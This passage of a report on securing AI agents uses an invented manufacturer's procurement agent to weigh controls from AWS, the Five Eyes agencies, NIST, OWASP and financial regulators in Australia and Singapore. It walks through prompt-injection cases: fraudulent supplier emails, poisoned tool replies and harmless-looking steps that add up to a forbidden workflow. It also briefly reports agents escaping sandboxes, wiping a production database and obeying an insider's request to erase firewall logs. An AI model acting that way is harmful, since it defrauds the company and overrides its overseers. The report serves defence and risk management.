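Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. It says that designs can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and that least privilege remains necessary. It also says the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background processes where stopping to ask a person is disruptive. The procurement agent is one such process.

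### Controls for agents already in use

In September 2026 AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published advice for companies that already have agents running or in development. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes its central line, "The model is never the control". AWS sells several products for putting the advice into practice, but the NCSC, which has no products to sell, reached much the same view.

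To enforce least privilege, AWS's *Agentic security* recommends giving each agent its own account with temporary, narrow credentials. It also recommends limiting database queries to what the requesting person may see, before the results reach the model. When the procurement agent answers Hartley Castings, its query would return only Hartley's records. The agent couldn't leak another supplier's prices, because they would never enter its context.

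Default settings can undo controls placed outside the model. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that a starter toolkit for AWS's agent platform gave agents very broad permissions. An attacker who took over one agent could read other agents' memories and run their code tools. AWS added a warning to its documentation after Unit 42 reported the problem.

The guidance treats denying tool calls by default as the most important control. A policy engine, a separate program that applies written rules, refuses every call that no rule permits. It works the same way whether or not an attacker has manipulated the model. One rule could allow the procurement agent to prepare a payment only if the account number matches the vendor record and the amount matches an open order. The engine can't check whether the vendor record is correct.

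Credentials need separate protection. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos, in an article that SC Media also ran as sponsored content, recommends that a separate process add the password to each request so that the agent never sees it. A tricked agent might still send the request, with the password, to an attacker's server. He therefore also suggests sealed tools, which let the agent fill in a few parameters but not choose the destination. He found no single project that fully provides this.

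Outbound restrictions apply to anything the agent sends. The manufacturer could let the agent write only to addresses already on file and block it from opening any web address the model composed. Given EchoLeak, someone should also check what each approved service will pass on.

Isolation matters more for coding agents. It usually means running the agent's program in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. McKerchar warns that agents have escaped from sandboxes, and that a sandbox doesn't stop the misuse of tools the agent needs for its job. The procurement agent, for example, would do its damage through the vendor database, which it needs to access.

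Logs should hold every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody, including the agent, can alter. The guidance also recommends monitoring the riskiest agents first and recording at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning the alerts. Those agents are already running during that month, when the alerts are least reliable, so the manufacturer could limit its agent to drafting until the month is over.

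When something goes wrong, the operator should simultaneously revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions, cut its outbound connections, disable its tools, and restrict its data access while increasing logging. Automatic triggers should suspend the agent without human confirmation. For the procurement agent, a suitable trigger might be three drafted bank changes in an hour. Cline's failed revocation is a good reason to rehearse containment.

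### Whether approvers notice bad requests

Under the AWS and SANS guidance, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the model's confidence score, and low-impact actions run unattended when the score is high. Impact is the better test because a model misled by an attacker may still have a very high confidence score.

There is more evidence about how approval fails than about how often it works. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports involved both. One prompt was a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained. These counts don't show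 what share of bad requests an attentive reviewer catches, which a risk manager would want to know.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context, while others print the raw command, which helps programmers but few other people. The paper also cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts ought to leave users more attention for each one, but the figure measures only interruptions.

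AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that people who must approve everything start approving by reflex, and that the company then shifts blame onto reviewers it has set up to fail. It recommends human approval only for high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions.

Invented figures for the manufacturer show why. If a clerk has to approve all 40 of the agent's actions each working day, the 20 attempted bank frauds make up one in 500 of the year's 10,000 requests. If the clerk sees only changes to bank details, there might be 60 genuine requests and 20 fraudulent ones, so one in four is fraudulent. Checking all 80 by phone, at 15 minutes a call, takes 20 hours a year. A clerk who regularly finds fraud is also more likely to keep looking for it.

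Even an attentive clerk can miss an attack spread over several requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action can be harmless on its own and still complete something the user forbade, and that approving actions one at a time can't reveal this. Suppose a fraudster writes on Monday to update Hartley's phone number, which the agent may do alone. On Thursday the fraudster asks for a new bank account, and the clerk rings the number on file, which is now the fraudster's. The paper recommends showing the reviewer the original intent, the exact action and its combined consequence. Here the approval screen should show that the phone number changed three days ago, the old and new account numbers, and the email itself rather than the agent's summary of it.

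### The procurement agent after these controls

| Step | Who decides | Rule outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort email and look up invoices | Agent alone | Queries return only that supplier's records |
| Tell a supplier when it will be paid | Agent alone | Standard wording, sent only to the address on file |
| Prepare a payment that matches an order and a delivery | Agent alone, and finance releases it as before | The account number comes from the vendor record, never from the email |
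| Prepare a payment that doesn't match | Clerk | The agent can only flag it |
| Change a bank account, phone number or email address | Clerk, after a call to a number from the original contract | A separate program applies the change, using a login the agent can't reach |
| Deactivate records, write to new addresses, open links, or save notes from emails | Nobody, because the company removes these tools | The policy engine refuses the call |

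Someone who forges Hartley's address to ask about an invoice gets nothing from this agent, because the answer goes to the real Hartley. A fraudster who controls Hartley's mailbox can still read Hartley's payment dates and try to fool the clerk, so the £10,000 limit on payments to a recently changed account stays in place.

The manufacturer loses the agent features that looked best in the sales demonstration. The agent can't negotiate, answer an unusual question in its own words, follow a link to a supplier's portal, or remember that a supplier prefers to be contacted on Fridays. Suppliers with new contact details have to wait for a clerk. The company keeps the sorting, matching and routine replies, which probably account for most of the hours it hoped to save.

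AWS suggests widening an agent's freedom one operation at a time, after recording what it recommended, what the person decided and how things turned out. This suits unmatched invoices, where a year of agreement between clerk and agent is informative, much better than bank details, where a year without a dispute may only mean that no competent fraudster tried. AWS also expects some boundaries to stay for the foreseeable future, however well the agent performs, because of the possible consequences.

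### What products offered by late 2026

McKerchar, writing no later than May 2026, found no mainstream agent product that had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. He names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, and says that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use. Sandboxing was much more widely available, though users mostly had to switch it on. Later research on CaMeL, including the October paper by Peters-Gill and colleagues, still tests experimental code.

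Policy checks on tool calls have gone further. AWS's agent platform, AgentCore, passes calls through a gateway that can inspect individual parameters, such as the amount of a payment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, customers can block all tools by default and then allow particular ones. As AWS describes it, the gateway checks the value itself but not its origin, which CaMeL also checks. The manufacturer would have to build that protection itself, for example by having the payment tool fetch account numbers directly from the vendor record.

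Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude Code stops less often to ask for its user's approval. A company that relied on developers approving each command should check whether its settings still require it.

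## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026: limits on what agents may do

On 1 May 2026 six cyber-security agencies advised organisations to give AI agents only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies are from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain their reasons in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It was the alliance's first joint guidance on agents, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is not binding, but a customer or an auditor may ask why a company did not follow it.

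### Five groups of risk

| Group | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation connects unvetted components, or checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling component and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
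| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or obeys an attacker | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread each other's errors | Overloaded agents accept invented results, and one then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents share a task that ends in an error, and their scattered logs hide which one caused it |

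The agencies don't rank these groups, though they call privilege a key concern. Contrary to some summaries, the guidance doesn't describe prompt injection as the most persistent threat. The agencies name prompt injection in five passages, starting with a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

The guidance discusses prompt injection mainly under behaviour, but an attacker's instructions also drive its privilege and structural examples. A company that copied the five headings into its risk register would therefore split one kind of attack across several entries. The manufacturer's own headings of process, data and systems put each loss under a single heading.

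### A low-risk tool with a route to payments

The agencies' privilege example closely resembles the invented manufacturer's procurement agent. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and write to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's low-risk tools and uses crafted requests to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the audit log shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

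The agencies write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges, which can happen in two ways. If the agent gives the tool its own login, the attacker can use that login directly. Otherwise, the attacker can put instructions in the tool's replies, which is indirect prompt injection through a tool instead of an email. Narrow, short-lived logins limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login, but they don't stop an agent from obeying instructions in a reply.

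Suppose the manufacturer's agent uses an outside service to convert foreign invoices into pounds. The agencies recommend validating tools' replies, which is easy here because the program around the model can accept a number and discard everything else. A false exchange rate would still get through, so the payment should also have to match the order. Free-text replies, such as the results of a search for company news, can't be checked as simply.

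The currency service's risk rating should depend on what the agent reading its replies can do, but a purchasing team would probably rate it as low-risk because it only converts currencies. If the manufacturer connects an existing agent to the payment system, every tool the agent already uses becomes riskier, although the tools haven't changed. The agencies therefore want organisations to check permissions at every call, not just once at launch.

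### Controls that prevent, detect and limit

Mondaq counts over 100 recommendations in the guidance. The agencies arrange them by stage in an agent's life and by who should act. The table groups some of them by how they affect an attack.

| Stage and audience | Prevent | Detect | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design (developers) | Rank instructions by source; give each agent its own cryptographic identity | Build in live monitoring | Separate agents by function; fix the paths an agent may follow |
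| Development (developers and vendors) | Filter inputs for injected instructions; allow only approved tools and versions | Attack the agent in a sandbox; log tool use | Keep a safe version to return to; cut permissions automatically when behaviour changes |
| Deployment (vendors and operators) | Model likely threats; write rules the agent can't override | Review every case where a rule blocked the agent | Widen access in phases; isolate high-risk agents |
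| Operation (vendors and operators) | Issue credentials only when a privileged action needs them; require human approval for high-impact actions | Compare the agent's reports with independent system logs | Cap the agent's use of resources; interrupt long-running tasks |

The manufacturer bought its agent, so it can carry out only the measures in the last two rows itself. It can turn the first two into questions for its supplier, which is roughly how the agencies suggest operators use them.

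The agencies link two kinds of control directly to prompt injection. One arranges the context so that the company's instructions outrank other text, and the other filters inputs for malicious instructions. Nasr and colleagues broke most defences of these kinds. The agencies themselves say that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks.

Some recommendations that the agencies make for other reasons protect better once an email has fooled the model. One is a central policy check on every request, much like the tool-call checks that AWS recommends. Another is human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a fraudster's email could persuade the agent that a payment needs none.

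The agencies also suggest having other agents approve moderately risky actions, but this adds less protection than it seems to. If a fraudulent email fools each of two agents 1% of the time, independently, it fools both once in 10,000 emails. But in the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat the most resistant model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. If the second agent is a weaker model reading the same email, both might be fooled 44 to 81 times in 10,000. The second agent would help more if it saw the proposed payment, the order and the vendor record, but not the email.

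The agencies want records of prompts, tool calls, memory use and the agent's reasoning, but they admit that these logs are large, repetitive and hard to search. They also warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. The manufacturer would probably catch more fraud with a few alerts for changed bank details or new recipients than by having someone read every log. Investigators would still need the full logs after a fraud.

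A company with two security staff can't carry out 100 recommendations, and the agencies don't say which to do first. The UK's NCSC published a shorter companion with eight practices drawn from a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The practices include least privilege, temporary credentials and an incident plan. The NCSC also says an agent isn't ready to launch if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, the requirement to understand those actions would rule out every agent, since nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a particular step. Containment is the easiest of the three to test, because someone can try to stop the agent and time how long it takes.

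### Only low-risk tasks?

Early in the document, the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their conclusion is milder and tells organisations to start with low-risk tasks and keep reassessing. The sections in between explain how to isolate high-risk agents and approve high-stakes actions, which implies that some organisations will give agents such work.

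The agencies' summaries also soften the rule. CISA (2026), announcing the guidance, leaves out the word "only" and asks organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. The NCSC expects benefits "particularly" where tasks are low-risk. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports the strict rule, then describes a gradual approach in which autonomy grows as controls mature. The most coherent reading is that the limit applies for now. But the agencies don't define a low-risk task or say what evidence would justify giving agents riskier ones.

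Many large companies have already gone beyond these limits. The AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents, published a briefing on agents that handle customer data, carry out transactions and connect to core systems. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports that 80% of the organisations surveyed had seen risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access. Only 21% of executives had a complete view of what their agents could access and do. The consortium benefits from alarming figures, so these percentages may be inflated.

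Smaller firms, by contrast, have few agents to give up, so the strict rule requires little change from them. In a survey covering December 2025 to February 2026, 43% of small and medium-sized Australian businesses reported using AI in some form, but they made little use of more complex tools such as agents, according to Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*.

The manufacturer's cost depends on which tasks it withholds from the agent. Suppose the agent saves 3,000 hours a year on sorting mail, matching invoices and sending routine replies, worth £90,000 at £30 an hour. Leaving changes of bank details to clerks would cost 20 hours of checks, or £600, and close the most obvious route to fraud. Banning the agent would also give up the £90,000, mainly to avoid smaller errors and a possible leak of suppliers' prices.

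The agencies say an agent may not be the best way to save those hours, and suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The manufacturer could show payment dates on its supplier portal, which would answer many enquiries without a model reading anything. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* emphasises this advice and mentions PocketOS, a start-up where an AI agent wiped the production database in nine seconds. Someone only watching that agent would have had no time to step in.

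A ban may also push staff towards tools the company can't see. The AIUC-1 briefing reports that 63% of employees who used AI tools in 2025 pasted sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts, and that breaches involving unapproved AI cost $670,000 more on average than other incidents. These figures are better evidence against banning office assistants than against banning a procurement agent, since a clerk would struggle to connect a private agent to the payment system.

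The phrase "low-risk task" can also mislead. Most reviewers would have called Cline's bug-sorting agent low-risk, even though it shared a cache with a release job. A company should classify an agent by the worst action an attacker could take through it. By that test, the manufacturer's agent is low-risk mainly because of what the company removes from it, and a new connection could reverse that rating.

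### Are existing frameworks enough?

The agencies recommend applying existing cyber-security frameworks to agents because AI systems are software on ordinary networks and face many of the same threats as other software. Practices such as identity management, monitoring and incident response therefore still apply. A separate AI security team would also need access to the same logs and the same power to disable accounts as the existing security team.

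The AIUC-1 briefing appears to contradict them. It covers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide, and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Both provide governance structures, such as risk committees and documentation requirements, but according to the briefing, neither specifies the technical controls that agents need, such as checks on the parameters of tool calls, logs of prompt injection and tests of whether a group of agents can be contained.

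The briefing seems right about the NIST framework. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), researchers at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and a Singaporean university, reached a similar conclusion and had no certificate to promote. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, they write that NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act set out principles but not specific technical measures.

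But companies can also draw on NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. It has long covered input validation, event logging and penetration testing, which are closely related to the three items missing from the briefing's two frameworks. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that organisations can manage the risk to AI with methods similar to those for any other software, once they have adapted the controls.

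Adapting them takes work. For example, the catalogue tells organisations to review accounts at an interval they choose. Once a year may suit a clerk's account, but the procurement agent's account needs a review whenever the company adds a tool or the supplier changes the model. The organisation in the agencies' example got into trouble because it never repeated the review.

NIST plans to publish ready-made adaptations, called overlays, for single agents and for groups of agents, and released the concept paper in August 2025. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed an outline only for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A company that follows the Five Eyes advice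 now has to write most of the agent-specific detail itself.

The agencies concede part of the briefing's case, describing the relevant standards as immature and admitting that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The agencies mostly discuss where to manage the risk, while the briefing discusses which controls to use.

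No one can yet show that specific standards reduce incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab that contributed to the briefing, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies compare organisations using technically specific frameworks with those relying on broad governance. He expects specific controls to help, as multi-factor authentication did. His lab also found that attacks bypassed Claude Haiku's safeguards in 72% of cases and GPT-4o's in 57%, but those attacks involved fine-tuning (training the model further), which a fraudster writing to the procurement agent can't do.

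### Agent-specific advice from NIST, OWASP and Singapore

Ordinary access control is weakest on identity, because when an agent acts under a clerk's login, nobody can tell which of them acted. In October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out NIST's ten principles for this problem, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record it can't alter. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

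NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaches its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it doesn't cover anything a prompt injection caused, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

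If the procurement agent prepares a payment to an unfamiliar account, the manufacturer won't know at first whether the agent followed instructions in an email or made a mistake on its own. The company will need to find out later, to decide whether to look for a fraudster or change the agent. In both cases it should first stop the agent, hold the payment and save the logs, so one procedure should cover the first few hours.

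OWASP's list is more useful for thinking of attacks than for choosing controls. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning, cascading failures and agents that mislead the people approving their actions. Prompt injection has no entry, but it can lead to most of the ten. The paper cites EchoLeak for goal hijacking and Amazon Q for tool misuse, and says these risks are not theoretical. That overstates both cases, since EchoLeak has no known victims and the Amazon Q prompt never ran.

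OWASP also recommends "least agency", which the security firm Aikido describes as granting only the autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. This goes further than least privilege. The procurement agent may need permission to prepare payments but not the freedom to decide when, so the company could let it prepare them only for invoices that match an order.

Khoo and colleagues offer something that the Five Eyes agencies don't, a method for deciding which controls a particular agent needs. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework works as follows:

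1. The developers list what the agent can do, such as search the web or make business transactions.
2. They look up the risks attached to each ability, and to the agent's components and design, in a shared register.
3. They score each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood.
4. They keep the risks that reach a minimum score on both scales. The organisation sets these minimums according to its risk appetite.
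5. They apply the controls listed for the remaining risks, and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The controls come in three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls, adopt or adapt those at Level 1, and consider those at Level 2 for high-risk systems. In one worked example, the assessment of a research agent starts with 38 risks. Ten meet the minimum scores for impact and likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites is one of the ten, scoring four for impact and five for likelihood.

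For that risk, Khoo and colleagues recommend a detector, a filter on web content, and structured search services in place of raw web pages. They warn that detectors trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and say that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically.

Requiring a minimum score on both scales is a weakness. In the research agent's case, the minimums are three for impact and four for likelihood. Suppose the manufacturer used the same minimums and scored the mass deactivation of vendor records as five for impact and two for likelihood. That risk would drop off the list, along with any control that only it required. A company can fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of five, however unlikely it looks. This matters especially for prompt injection, because its likelihood can rise long before anyone revises the scores.

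## APRA and the MAS: agents under risk rules for financial firms

A manufacturer can ignore the Five Eyes advice without breaking any rule, but banks, insurers and pension funds have less freedom because supervisors license them, inspect how they manage risk and can penalise them. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) told the firms it supervises in 2026 that existing standards already cover AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, wrote guidelines specifically for AI.

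### What APRA found

In late 2025 APRA examined how a selected group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (who run Australia's pension funds) used AI. APRA (2026) reported its findings in a letter of 30 April to every firm it supervises. All the firms in the group were adopting AI, and many were testing or introducing it for work such as loan applications and insurance claims. APRA names no firms and gives no counts beyond "many" and "few", so the letter does not show how common each reported weakness is.

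Directors were keen on what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many boards didn't yet know enough to challenge management about the risks. They relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and gave too little attention to unpredictable model behaviour and its effect on critical operations. A vendor's demonstration of the procurement agent would show it matching invoices, but a board would learn more from the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts, the worst action the agent's login permits, and the time staff needed to stop the agent in a rehearsal.

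APRA now expects boards to understand AI well enough to question managers, and to keep its use within the firm's risk appetite. It also wants clear triggers for action when AI doesn't work as expected. For the procurement agent, one trigger might be a payment that reaches a supplier's changed bank account without anyone phoning the supplier to confirm the change. The agent would then lose the power to prepare payments until someone had found out why this happened.

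APRA lists prompt injection among the "common attack pathways observed", along with data leakage, insecure integrations and the manipulation of autonomous agents. It doesn't say whether attackers had used these pathways against the firms or its staff had only identified them as possible, so the list isn't evidence of incidents.

According to the findings on controls, firms had not yet adapted their management of logins and permissions to AI agents. The amount and speed of AI-assisted programming strained their checks on software changes, and their security tests left gaps. Some staff used AI tools outside the approved controls. Many firms relied on written policy or on detecting problems afterwards instead of technical restrictions. A policy that forbids an action has the same weakness as an instruction in an agent's prompt, because neither can block a tool call.

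Some firms depended on a single provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. Their contracts often lacked terms on audits, model updates and incident notices. Many products also contain AI from companies further up the supply chain, and firms can't inspect it.

APRA also criticised how firms checked their AI. Firms tended to test at a single point in time or examine a sample, and few monitored continuously. Risk and audit teams often lacked the skills to assess agents. Sampling is particularly weak against prompt injection. If an auditor checks 50 of the procurement agent's payments and none of the 50 emails behind them contained an attack, the audit has not tested how the agent responds to one, even if every payment was correct.

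### Existing standards and no new rules

APRA added no rules in the letter and named no particular standards. It describes its framework as technology-neutral and refers to "existing prudential standards", which are legally binding and which most firms accepted as applying to AI. The standards most relevant to an agent are the following.

| Standard | What APRA requires | Consequence for an agent |
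| --- | --- | --- |
| CPS 220, risk management | A risk appetite approved by the board and a framework for managing material risks (trustees follow a similar standard, SPS 220) | The board's limits on fraud and data loss also cover losses that an agent causes |
| CPS 230, operational risk, in force since July 2025 | Firms identify critical operations, set tolerances for disruption, test continuity plans and manage important suppliers | Where a critical operation uses the agent, the firm must be able to continue without it |
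| CPS 234, information security, in force since July 2019 | Controls that match the threats and the sensitivity of the data, regular tests, and checks on suppliers that hold the data | The firm has to test the controls around the agent, even if a supplier runs it |

APRA also criticises firms for treating AI as "just another technology". Although its rules are technology-neutral, meeting them can take different work for AI. CPS 234 requires a firm to test its controls but does not prescribe how. A firm that tests the procurement agent as it would test payroll software will check that the right input gives the right output, and could easily miss an attack that works once in 100 attempts.

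The disadvantage for firms is that they have to decide for themselves what is adequate, and APRA judges the result later. APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risk in proportion to their size and complexity. It is also considering whether it needs further policy. A detailed rulebook would be more predictable, but APRA would have had to guess how agents would fail.

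### Singapore's inventory and risk ratings

The MAS published its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Unlike breaching an MAS notice, ignoring its guidelines isn't an offence, but the MAS can consider whether a firm followed them when it assesses the firm.

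The MAS expects each firm to keep an inventory of its AI. Entries should include the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable, as The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports. The November 2025 draft had a longer list of fields, which Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* sets out. If a bank bought the manufacturer's procurement agent to deal with its own suppliers, the entry might look like this:

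| Field in the draft | Entry for the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose and scope | Answers suppliers and prepares payments, but can't change bank details |
| Model type | Language model that the agent's supplier hosts, with its name and version |
| Data used | Suppliers' emails, vendor records, orders |
| Dependencies | Payment limit, policy engine, currency service |
| Risk rating | High before controls, medium after them |
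| Validation | Date and result of the last attack test |
| Roles | Head of procurement owns it, and the night engineer may stop it |

The dependencies field is easy to fill in badly. According to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, the draft didn't count tools that only follow predefined rules as AI. The £10,000 payment limit is such a tool, so someone could raise it to £100,000 without touching any system in the inventory, and the agent's rating would then be wrong. The bank could also add a field for who outside the bank can write text that the agent reads.

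Each entry needs a rating of its risk materiality, meaning how much harm the AI could do to the firm, its customers or others. In the draft, firms had to rate it before controls (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk) on at least three dimensions. Impact is the size of the possible harm, complexity covers how novel and hard to understand the AI is, and reliance covers how much the firm lets the AI do without a person. The Straits Times reports that the final guidelines also tell firms to consider the degree of autonomy.

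The draft defined AI as a model, a system or a use case. A firm can therefore give the same model a low risk rating for writing advertisements and a high one for preparing payments. This fits the attack tests, in which the same model resisted every attack in one task but often failed in another.

Lower-risk uses need only basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information. A use is lower-risk if poor performance by the AI is unlikely to cause material harm. Examples in The Straits Times include drafting emails and summarising internal meeting notes.

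A firm that rates an AI agent by the harm its poor performance would cause could underestimate the risk of attacks. An office assistant that writes clumsy emails does little harm, so a firm might decide that Copilot needs only basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information. That ban wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot fetched the files itself. A firm can avoid this mistake by rating Copilot, like Cline's bug-sorting agent, by the worst an attacker could do through it.

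### Controls, changes from the draft and start dates

The MAS expects firms to apply controls throughout an AI system's life, in proportion to its risk. The Business Times lists data governance, testing, human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management among these controls. Some other items, such as fairness to customers, matter a great deal for lending decisions but hardly at all for an agent that pays invoices.

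Firms remain responsible for AI they buy. A firm should obtain enough assurance from the supplier and add its own controls where that assurance falls short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report. If the remaining risk is more than it is willing to accept, the firm should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. For the procurement agent, assurance would mean recent attack tests with the same safeguards switched on, and the payment limit would be one of the bank's own controls. If the supplier refused to share its tests, the bank would have to run its own or give the agent less to do.

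ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian financial markets, had asked the MAS to base oversight on context, use and impact. It also wanted the MAS to rely on existing frameworks, such as its Technology Risk Management Guidelines, so that firms wouldn't have to run parallel processes. The MAS accepted part of this. The draft guidelines proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight for firms with material AI risks, but the final guidelines let firms use existing structures that provide adequate oversight instead of setting up a separate AI committee. The guidelines still cover all forms of AI.

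Firms also got more time than the single 12-month transition proposed in the draft. They must meet the expectations on board oversight, inventories and risk ratings from 7 October 2027, and those on controls, staff skills and technology by 7 October 2028. A firm could therefore rate an agent high-risk and run it for a year before having to meet the expectations on controls. Older MAS rules on technology and continuity still apply in the meantime, and the firm would find it hard to justify the delay to the MAS once it had documented the risk. Australian firms have no such interval because APRA's standards already apply.

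### What the MAS says about agents

The MAS's November 2025 draft guidelines named prompt injection as a risk of generative AI, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). The final guidelines also cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

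The MAS has published more detailed material elsewhere. In March 2026 it released a toolkit, with a handbook that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped write. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) says the toolkit extends to agents. A separate white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, covers controls on agents while they are running. Firms have applied its approach to payments, among other uses, by letting agents carry out routine transactions "within predefined mandates", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*.

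A mandate states what an agent may do and for whom. Two days after the guidelines came out, the MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said firms must be able to ensure that agents stay within users' instructions, the firm's policies and its risk limits. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) also quotes him calling for controls on authority, permissions and identity. The risk limits are the easiest part to guarantee against prompt injection, because ordinary software can enforce them.

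In November 2026 Chia announced a protocol called "Know Your Agent", under which a bank would establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before accepting its instructions. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (2026) reports that Chia also said he wouldn't advise people to give personal agents the logins to their financial accounts. The MAS will set up a trial in which companies use agents to manage their cash and make payments. Each company will set its agent's mandate, and the banks will decide the terms on which they accept the agent's instructions.

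Supervision could affect unregulated companies through such arrangements. If the manufacturer later let its agent send payments directly to a bank, the bank might ask which accounts the agent may pay and up to what amount. A list of approved accounts would stop payments to unlisted accounts, but not to a fraudster whose account was already on the list.

### Is the procurement agent part of a critical operation?

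Under CPS 230, an operation is critical if disruption beyond the firm's tolerance would materially harm its customers or its role in the financial system. APRA expects banks to treat customer payments and deposits as critical, and insurers to do the same for claims processing, unless they can justify otherwise.

A bank that pays its own suppliers two weeks late will annoy them, but few customers will notice. So the bank could reasonably classify its procurement agent as non-critical, provided the agent can't reach the systems that move customers' money. An insurer might use the same product to deal with car repairers. The agent reads repairers' emails, edits their records and prepares payments, but these payments are part of processing claims. If they stop, repairers may stop work and customers will wait for their cars, so the insurer should treat the agent as supporting a critical operation.

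In Singapore, the MAS asks firms in its business continuity guidelines to identify critical business services and set a recovery time for each. Its technology-risk notice for banks defines a critical system as one whose failure would seriously disrupt the bank or its service to customers. Banks must keep unscheduled downtime of each critical system to no more than four hours in any 12 months. A bank might therefore hesitate to stop a suspicious agent if doing so would bring down a critical system. It can avoid this conflict by designing the process to run without the agent.

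Ownership is simpler. APRA wants clear accountability from design to decommissioning, and the MAS wants the inventory to identify the people accountable. At the insurer, the head of claims would own the agent, as the head of procurement does at the manufacturer.

### Tolerance and fallback

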